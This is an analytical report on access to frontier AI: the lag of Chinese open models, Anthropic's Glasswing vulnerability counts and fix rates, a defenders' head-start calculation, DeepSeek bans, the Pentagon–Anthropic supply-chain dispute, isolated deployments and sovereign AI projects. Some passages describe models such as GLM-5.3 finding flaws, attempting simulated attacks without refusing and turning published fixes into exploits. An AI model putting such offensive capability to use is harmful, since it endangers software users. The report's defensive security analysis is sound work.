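Reuters' sources named both safeguards and computing limits as causes of the delay, and their effects can't be separated because both hit the same companies within a few months. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it doesn't easily explain why GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule, although data centres may have become cautious before then. The causes also reinforce each other, because developers with fewer chips have more to gain from copying and need more chips if they can't copy.

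DeepSeek, which is moving to Huawei's chips, is of limited use as a comparison. Tom's Hardware reports that it also has trouble with distillation, and changing chips can by itself delay a model. The evidence on Z.ai and Moonshot comes from unnamed people, and a company may prefer to blame foreign restrictions for its own problems.

### Whether other models find the same flaws

The lag matters less if weaker models can already find the flaws that defenders are racing to fix. In Anthropic's comparison test in June, several weaker models could identify the flaws in the Amazon demonstration, but those flaws were minor and already known.

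Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This suggests that the stronger model found many flaws the older one had missed, though Mozilla may also have become better at using such tools between the two versions. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits other AI models as well as Mythos Preview. The count also depends on definitions, since Mozilla's security advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries, some of which combine many separate defects, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*.

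Open models have since begun to find previously unknown vulnerabilities. Kumari reports that researchers at Anthropic used GLM-5.3 to find some in a browser, hardware drivers and network equipment. People guided that work, so it doesn't show what the model would find alone. Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated attacks without human guidance. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

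### Calculating the head start

The defenders' head start is the time left over if they finish their repairs before attackers can get a similar model:

Head start = catch-up lag − (time to find and report a flaw + time to write a fix + time to install it)

Some of these times are documented. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to fix. By convention, researchers publish a flaw's details 90 days after discovering it or, if it is fixed sooner, about 45 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. The 45 days are an allowance, and many users take longer. The table assumes either 30 or 90 days to find and report a flaw, and treats a month as 30 days.

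| Find and report + fix + install | Total | Four-month lag | Six-month lag | Nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + 14 + 45 days | 89 days | 31 days | 91 days | 181 days |
| 30 + 90 + 45 days | 165 days | −45 days | 15 days | 105 days |
| 90 + 90 + 45 days | 225 days | −105 days | −45 days | 45 days |

With a six-month lag, a defender who works quickly finishes three months early, while one who is slow at each stage finishes six weeks late. Speeding up repairs can therefore matter as much as holding back the model for longer. The two-week average is probably too optimistic for most flaws because it covers only completed fixes, and maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May.

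The formula also leaves out attackers who work backwards from a published fix, the danger that worried Elderson at the ECB. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Once a fix is public, attackers can use models they already have, so the catch-up lag offers users little protection until they install the fix. The positive numbers in the table are most reliable for flaws whose fixes stay secret until the update ships. Fixes are hard to keep secret in open-source software, where anyone can read the changes.

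### What Project Glasswing has fixed

By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered high or critical in severity. Anthropic has also used its models to scan open-source software. Its public dashboard shows that by 2 November it had found 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had checked 6,376. It had reported 5,087 to the people who maintain each program and knew of fixes for 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

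In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the reported flaws, compared with 12 per cent on Anthropic's own figures.

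KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, reconciles the two counts. Anthropic's 629 includes every fix it knows maintainers have released, whether or not they answered its report, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". The choice affects the trend more than the total. VulnCheck counted 15 new fixes between early September and early November. Anthropic's wider count rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 reported for September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier post by the same VulnCheck researcher. Repairs continued, although Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws in those two months.

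Reporting is also a bottleneck. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a total of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes in June. Anthropic has since reported about 700 a month, and at that rate it would need roughly four years to report the remaining 33,000. Many will turn out to be harmless or already known, but even a one-year delay in reporting a flaw is long enough to use up any head start in the table.

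To speed things up, Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without an outside check. Some maintainers had asked for this, but it left them to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports by November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine were still undecided. Other maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

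Anthropic's accuracy figure is much higher, at 94.2 per cent, but it covers only the flaws that outside firms checked, about 17 per cent of the total. It also counts real flaws that someone else had already reported or that the maintainer won't fix. Claude's severity ratings are less reliable. In September Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

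VulnCheck treats the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as another sign of waste. They may also show that other people are finding the same flaws independently, although some could be repeats within Anthropic's own work. If other defenders can find a flaw without Mythos, some attackers probably can too. Of the flaws published by September, maintainers had fixed 18 before Anthropic reported them.

Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start would also produce a low number, since the aim is to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing these flaws with similar ones that nobody had fixed early.

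None of these counts include the repairs that partners make to their own products. KIberblick points out that if Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes a flaw in its own software, nothing appears in the ledger. Anthropic noted in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes. These repairs may be Glasswing's largest benefit, but they are the hardest for outsiders to measure, and for now most of the information about them comes from Anthropic and its partners.

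### The cost to defenders outside the programme

Organisations without access to a restricted model still benefit when a partner fixes software they use, provided they install the update. They get no help with code that only they run, such as a hospital's own booking system, because no partner will scan it. Vetting expanded in October, which let more of them apply, but those still waiting for approval lose time to prepare.

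Most attackers don't have the restricted model either, so an excluded defender is not immediately at a disadvantage. The disadvantage appears when an open model catches up and both sides get it on the same day, because the attacker needs to find only one usable flaw while the defender has to find and fix as many as possible. A partner with access to the restricted model would have started that work months earlier.

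Public models reduce this problem. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security in the spring, companies used it with Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thinks they were this fast largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer. Open models can also help in an emergency. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences of this kind can stop many later attacks. Papadatos disagrees, arguing that a criminal group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

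The main problem for many small open-source teams is a shortage of people to check and repair code, which a better model would not solve. TechSpot reports that some large technology companies expect to reassign thousands of engineers for months to work through the flaws AI finds in their products, while small teams maintain much of the open-source software that the internet depends on. Exclusion probably does the most harm to organisations in between, such as a regional bank with a capable security team and plenty of private code but no approval to use the model. No one can tell from Glasswing's published figures how many flaws those organisations would have fixed with access.

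## How users and states have withdrawn or built alternatives

Some organisations refuse AI services available to them, usually because they distrust the provider or the government behind it. Others want a service but fear losing it, so they look for a substitute. Officials and executives announced many such plans in 2026, but there is much less evidence that they have changed what they use or buy.

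### Bans on DeepSeek and on chatbots at work

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model and a free chatbot in January 2025, and governments began to ban the service within weeks. Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan told its government agencies not to use DeepSeek, and on 4 February Australia ordered its agencies to remove it from their devices. Several South Korean ministries imposed similar bans, as did several American states, starting with Texas. Governments were concerned because the chatbot stored users' data in China, where the government can compel companies to hand it over. Anthropic later gave the same reason for refusing Chinese-owned customers.

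These worries apply much less to R1's weights, which anyone can download. A ministry that runs R1 on its own servers sends no data to China, though the model may still give slanted answers or write insecure code. Microsoft was offering R1 to customers on its own cloud when its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees could not use the DeepSeek app.

South Korea's privacy regulator stopped new downloads of the DeepSeek app in February 2025 but allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy policy. Bans on government devices are likely to last longer because they stem from concerns about Chinese law, which DeepSeek cannot change.

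Some employers restricted American chatbots in 2023. Samsung barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. JPMorgan and Apple also imposed limits. Cisco, a networking equipment maker, surveyed 2,600 privacy and security professionals in 12 countries for a report in early 2024. Of these, 27 per cent said their organisation had banned generative AI, at least temporarily, and 63 per cent said their organisation limited what data staff could enter.

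Some employers resumed using AI services once they could get a version they controlled. They had objected to the terms of consumer products. JPMorgan gave about 200,000 employees access to outside models through its own portal. The US House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot assistant from staff devices in March 2024 and began introducing a version with stronger data protection in September 2025.

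### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department instead complained that Anthropic wouldn't let it use Claude for everything it wanted. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives Anthropic's account from a court filing. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that the policy allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

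The two sides never settled those last points. In early March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise government systems. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that no American company had received it before. Hegseth used two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two federal courts, which have since reached opposite results.

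Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic in August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found the government had violated the company's constitutional rights by punishing it for criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

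In Washington, an appeals panel upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

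Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the panel had taken a law aimed at hostile foreigners and applied it to practically every government contractor. The objection is serious for the AI industry because every major provider trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the panel's reasoning, any of them could become a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon disliked its refusals. The Pentagon has a fair point that an army can't rely on a tool that may refuse an order halfway through an operation. But it could have met that need by buying another model, without telling its contractors what to use.

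The government responded on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number of cases to base a forecast on.

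For now, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems, and its contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work. MeriTalk notes that contractors may still use it in other work. An aircraft maker could therefore use Claude to design an airliner but would have to keep it out of a fighter programme, which takes effort if the same engineers work on both. Other federal agencies can still use Anthropic's products.

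Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that the government's actions and attitudes towards it could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Models on isolated networks

Some customers reduce a provider's control by running a model on their own network. In an isolated deployment, the provider or a contractor installs the model on computers that the customer controls and that have little or no internet connection. The strictest form is an air gap, in which the network has no cable or radio link to any other. Staff check updates, then bring them in on physical media.

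In 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a separate cloud for American intelligence agencies to use with top-secret material. GPT-4 had been on sale to the public for about 14 months by then. Microsoft told Bloomberg the work took 18 months. The model could read the files analysts gave it but did not learn from them.

The main benefit is that requests never leave the customer's network, so neither the provider nor its government can read them. Nobody outside can switch the model off either. A government could forbid the provider to send new versions or offer support, but the installed copy would keep working, unless its licence required regular renewal.

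An isolated model also changes only when its owner changes it. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs a software-monitoring company, recounts a conversation with a manager at a large cloud provider about "silent failures" after the June cut-off. Many organisations had set their automated processes to use Anthropic's latest model, and when it disappeared, the processes stopped without triggering an alert. The account is second-hand and Upadhyaya sells monitoring, but the mistake is plausible. A hosted service with a tested fallback would also have avoided it.

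Isolation has drawbacks. A customer that installs the newest model once a year uses one that is six months old on average, about as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight models. The customer must also buy enough hardware for its busiest hour. If the machines stand idle 80 per cent of the time, each answer costs about five times as much as it would on machines in constant use. The provider can no longer watch for misuse, so the customer must monitor its own staff.

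Providers of closed models have another reason to be reluctant to offer isolated deployment, since it puts the weights on somebody else's computers, where they may be easier to steal. Customers who want full control therefore often have to choose an open-weight model.

An isolated copy of Claude would have settled only part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It would still have refused whatever Anthropic had trained it to refuse. But Anthropic could not have added new restrictions remotely, and the appeals judges thought such changes were among the things the department could reasonably fear.

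### What firms say about switching

Zapier, an American company that sells software for connecting apps and AI models, surveyed 542 executives at large US firms before the June shutdown. Pipeline reports that 74 per cent said losing their AI vendor would disrupt daily operations or leave them unable to function. According to Zapier, 27 per cent relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations.

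Of the executives surveyed, 89 per cent believed they could switch vendors within a month, but 58 per cent of those who had tried said the move had failed or had taken far more effort than expected. Zapier has a commercial interest in such results because it sells tools for switching. Still, the gap between the two answers suggests that many executives had never tested their plans.

Capgemini, a French consulting firm, later surveyed executives at 1,300 large organisations in 11 countries and got longer estimates. CNA's *Boards prepare for digital infrastructure shocks, survey says* reported in September that nearly half said replacing a critical provider would take between three months and a year, and more than a third said it would take longer than a year. At most about a fifth expected to replace one within three months.

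The Zapier and Capgemini surveys do not establish that the June shutdown made executives more pessimistic, because neither put the same question to the same firms before and after June. They also covered different subjects. Zapier asked Americans about AI vendors, while Capgemini asked people in many countries about critical digital infrastructure, including services that are much harder to replace than a chatbot. Capgemini's Nicolas Gaudilliere, who led the study, also cited attacks on data centres and telecoms networks in Ukraine and the Middle East as examples of what had made the risks visible.

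Capgemini found that some companies, including Airbus, had begun to reduce their dependence on key suppliers. Organisations were mostly concentrating on keeping control of their most valuable data and AI models, and few were replacing suppliers entirely.

### What customers did after the shutdown

Payment records are better evidence than surveys. Ramp, an American company that handles business payments, tracks how many US businesses pay each AI provider. Its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that 34.4 per cent of businesses were paying Anthropic in April, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that the share was 43.5 per cent in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June.

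The June figure was therefore about 42.4 per cent, which means Anthropic gained an average of 4 percentage points a month in May and June but only 1.1 in July. Its growth slowed after the shutdown, but customers did not leave in large numbers. OpenAI, the obvious alternative, had a weak July by Ramp's count. The slowdown may simply reflect how many likely customers Anthropic had already won.

The newspaper article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the company's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's restrictions on Fable, and has since rebounded. Because this revenue includes sales abroad, the rebound makes a mass departure of foreign customers unlikely, though growth in the United States could hide a smaller one.

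Fable 5 did less well. Using Ramp's data, Fortune (2026) reports that two months after its release, the model accounted for 11 per cent of companies' spending with Anthropic, and that this share had stopped growing. Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5, released in late July, soon overtook it. Price is the most likely reason. Caution may also have contributed a little, because the June order had not applied to Anthropic's less capable models, and a company that wanted to avoid another interruption could reasonably have preferred Opus.

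Ramp's figures show that American businesses mostly carried on as before. They can't show whether foreign firms reacted more strongly, which would be the best test of whether cut-offs drive customers away. They also can't show whether companies have arranged backup providers, because a company that pays Anthropic and has since opened an account with a European provider still counts as one Anthropic customer.

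At least one customer went to court instead. SC Media UK reports that Legion, a start-up that makes AI for lawyers, filed a claim on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models.

European public bodies have been slow to leave American suppliers of older services such as email. Cybernews' *Brussels wants to tackle US tech* describes an analysis by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, which found that about 70 per cent of EU institutions and agencies still routed their email through American-owned servers. Microsoft alone served more than half. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had said in July that Europe could not depend on others for crucial technologies, but the Commission itself used American-owned servers.

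Countries differ widely in how much they would have to move from American cloud providers. Playtech's *Europa vrea să scape de dependența de giganții tech americani* covers a study by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland, who analysed 23,876 web domains in 158 countries to estimate the share of national government websites that ran on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud. The estimated share was 56.1 per cent in Finland and 50.9 per cent in Britain, but 9.3 per cent in France and 2.9 per cent in Germany.

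The researchers attribute part of Britain's high figure to a government policy that encourages cloud services. The best version of their method identified the right host 83 per cent of the time in a test on 269 known services, so small differences between countries mean little. They did not measure AI use. They compiled the list of sites in spring 2026, and repeating the study would show whether governments have moved since the shutdown.

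### Britain's sovereign projects

"Sovereign AI" usually means AI that a country can build or run without depending on foreigners. Governments were pursuing it well before the June shutdown, which strengthened the case for it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries by January 2026, according to Lawfare.

The backers of a British industry plan for a national model announced it four days before the Fable 5 shutdown. Cosine, a London start-up, is developing the model, called Lumen Sovereign, with banks, telecoms companies and arms makers. Tech.eu (2026) lists BT, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems among them. Cosine aims to deploy the model by the end of 2026 and says customers will be able to run it on isolated networks. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* later called the shutdown the perfect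 example of the risk that such a model would reduce.

The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reports that the partners had signed only memoranda of understanding, not contracts, and that Cosine had raised only $8 million. Cosine plans to train the model from scratch on data covering more than 30 kinds of regulated work, using the government's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol.

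That computing time comes from the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme, which offers each start-up up to 1 million chip-hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* reports that Isambard-AI has 5,400 of the company's chips. The whole machine could therefore supply the maximum allocation in about eight days. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that allocation would be worth $3 million, while forecasters expect a frontier training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

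Lumen Sovereign is therefore very unlikely to match frontier models in general ability, but it could still be useful for narrower work. Cosine's coding models handle languages such as COBOL and Ada, which run much of Britain's banking and defence software and which most AI tools handle badly. That would help a bank maintain its old systems, but it would not replace a Mythos-class model for finding new software flaws.

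The British government is also funding work to make suppliers easier to replace. On 2 December it awarded the first two contracts from a £180 million procurement scheme, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure. Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one AI model for another without rebuilding the underlying systems.

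Together, the two contracts use less than 3 per cent of the scheme's budget. They address the June problem more directly than a national model does, because a user who can change models within a day has less to fear from losing one. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on an open letter in which technology executives warned in September that Britain risked losing resilience and influence. They asked for 40 times the budget of the Sovereign AI programme.

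### The European Union and regional models

The European Commission announced its Technological Sovereignty Package around the time of the June shutdown. According to RUSI, it includes an open-source software strategy that covers European-made AI tools and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand the infrastructure that frontier AI needs. The Act could also impose sovereignty requirements on companies that sell cloud and AI services to public bodies.

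The Commission puts the proposal's cost at up to €18 billion. Cybernews' *US tech lobbies warn Europe* reports that research funded by CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, puts it at €115 billion over a decade, with up to €80 billion falling on the private sector. CCIA points to an article in the proposal that would let the Commission extend strict requirements to selected private industries. If the Commission never used that power, the cost would probably be much closer to its estimate. Critics of the research add that European customers already pay American cloud companies billions of euros a year.

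The EU also plans very large computing centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several of them, and the plan has grown since. Each centre would have about 100,000 advanced chips, more than 18 times as many as Isambard-AI. That should be enough to train a large model, but the centre would also need researchers, data and, probably, chips from Nvidia.

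Elsewhere, public institutions have built models for languages that American companies serve poorly. SEA-LION, from the national programme AI Singapore, covers the languages of South-East Asia. Latam-GPT, which a Chilean research centre leads, draws on material from across Latin America. Their budgets are tiny by frontier standards:

| Project | Money | Starting point | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
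| Lumen Sovereign | $8 million raised by Cosine, plus state computing time | Trained from scratch | Isambard-AI, built on Nvidia chips |
| SEA-LION | Part of a S$70 million national programme | Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, for recent versions | Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, for the first version |
| Latam-GPT | About $550,000 reported at launch | Meta's Llama | Amazon's cloud, for the first version |

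AI Singapore reported that its Qwen-based model outperformed other open models up to a fairly large size on its own tests of Southeast Asian languages. This result doesn't show that the model could write complex software or defend a network. If the United States cut off access to its models, a Thai or Indonesian ministry could use the Singaporean model to answer citizens' questions, but the ministry's programmers would need a stronger one.

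The strongest alternative to US models at present is probably Chinese. In October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, which combines tests in fields such as finance and software, gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 68.9 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.0 and GPT-6 Astra 63.1. The highest-scoring model from outside the United States was MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, with 55.2. No European model was in the top six.

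Chinese developers are already benefiting from this demand. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI expects countries in those regions to rely even more on open models if access to American models becomes a matter of national security.

### Building a national model or negotiating access

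Supporters of national models value control more than benchmark scores. BAE Systems' *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model* argues that Britain could adapt its own model quickly to new threats without asking anyone's permission, keep sensitive data at home and train skilled workers. BAE belongs to the Lumen coalition and sells to the armed forces, so it would benefit from spending on such a model. Its argument about control is still reasonable for work that a government could not lawfully send to a foreign data centre.

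The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, advises Australia against trying to build its own frontier model. It cites the billion-dollar cost of a frontier training run and notes that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have each invested heavily in domestic AI without producing a model comparable to the best American or Chinese ones. Performance matters most in security work such as finding malicious software, where a weaker model could leave a defender exposed to attack.

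The Centre instead recommends that Australia argue for trusted allies to get priority access to the strongest models. If that failed, Washington could limit the most powerful models to allies' security agencies and vetted defenders. Independent experts, including Australia's AI safety institute, would assess alleged jailbreaks so that officials blocked models only on evidence others could check. The Centre also recommends spending Australian money on data centres, specialised data and critical minerals, where the country has advantages.

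This plan is weak because the US government can change its mind. Australia is a close ally, yet by the Centre's own account it waited two months for Mythos Preview. Its defence minister, Richard Marles, called the June controls "teething problems". Other allies were less relaxed, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes their governments' reactions as mixed. Negotiated access is worth seeking because it is cheap and gives defenders better tools, but it offers no protection if relations worsen.

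Woodward and Rogoyski take a middle position in their August paper on Britain's critical infrastructure. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) sets out their five recommendations:

- Run frontier AI locally as protection against a foreign "kill switch", without trying to build a British frontier model.
- Put the risk of losing access on national risk registers and into procurement terms.
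- Negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.
- Invest in AI at a level that a mid-sized country can afford, and especially in training people.
- Keep paying for basic security.

The advice on contracts follows from events in June, when Anthropic could not have kept a promise to a British customer without breaking American law. The advice on basic security fits the NCSC's finding that attackers with AI were exploiting old weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on fixing these weaknesses currently buys more protection than a pound spent on training an advanced model.

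Local deployment is difficult because American providers would have to agree to install their closed models in Britain, probably with the US government's permission. The alternative is an open-weight model, but the two researchers see a risk there too. The United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, Washington would control both Britain's main supply and its fallback.

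Most of these alternatives still depend on someone else, usually Nvidia for chips and often a Chinese or American developer for weights. This dependence is less urgent than relying on a hosted service, because chips and weights already in a country keep working after a cut-off. The country would have perhaps a few years to react before its hardware was badly out of date, but only months before its model was.

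A fallback can also be useful without matching frontier models, since even a partial substitute weakens the threat of a cut-off. Australia could follow the Studies Centre's advice and still keep an open-weight model ready on its own servers. That model would only need to handle work that cannot stop, such as running hospitals and tax systems, and Australia could negotiate access to frontier models for the rest.
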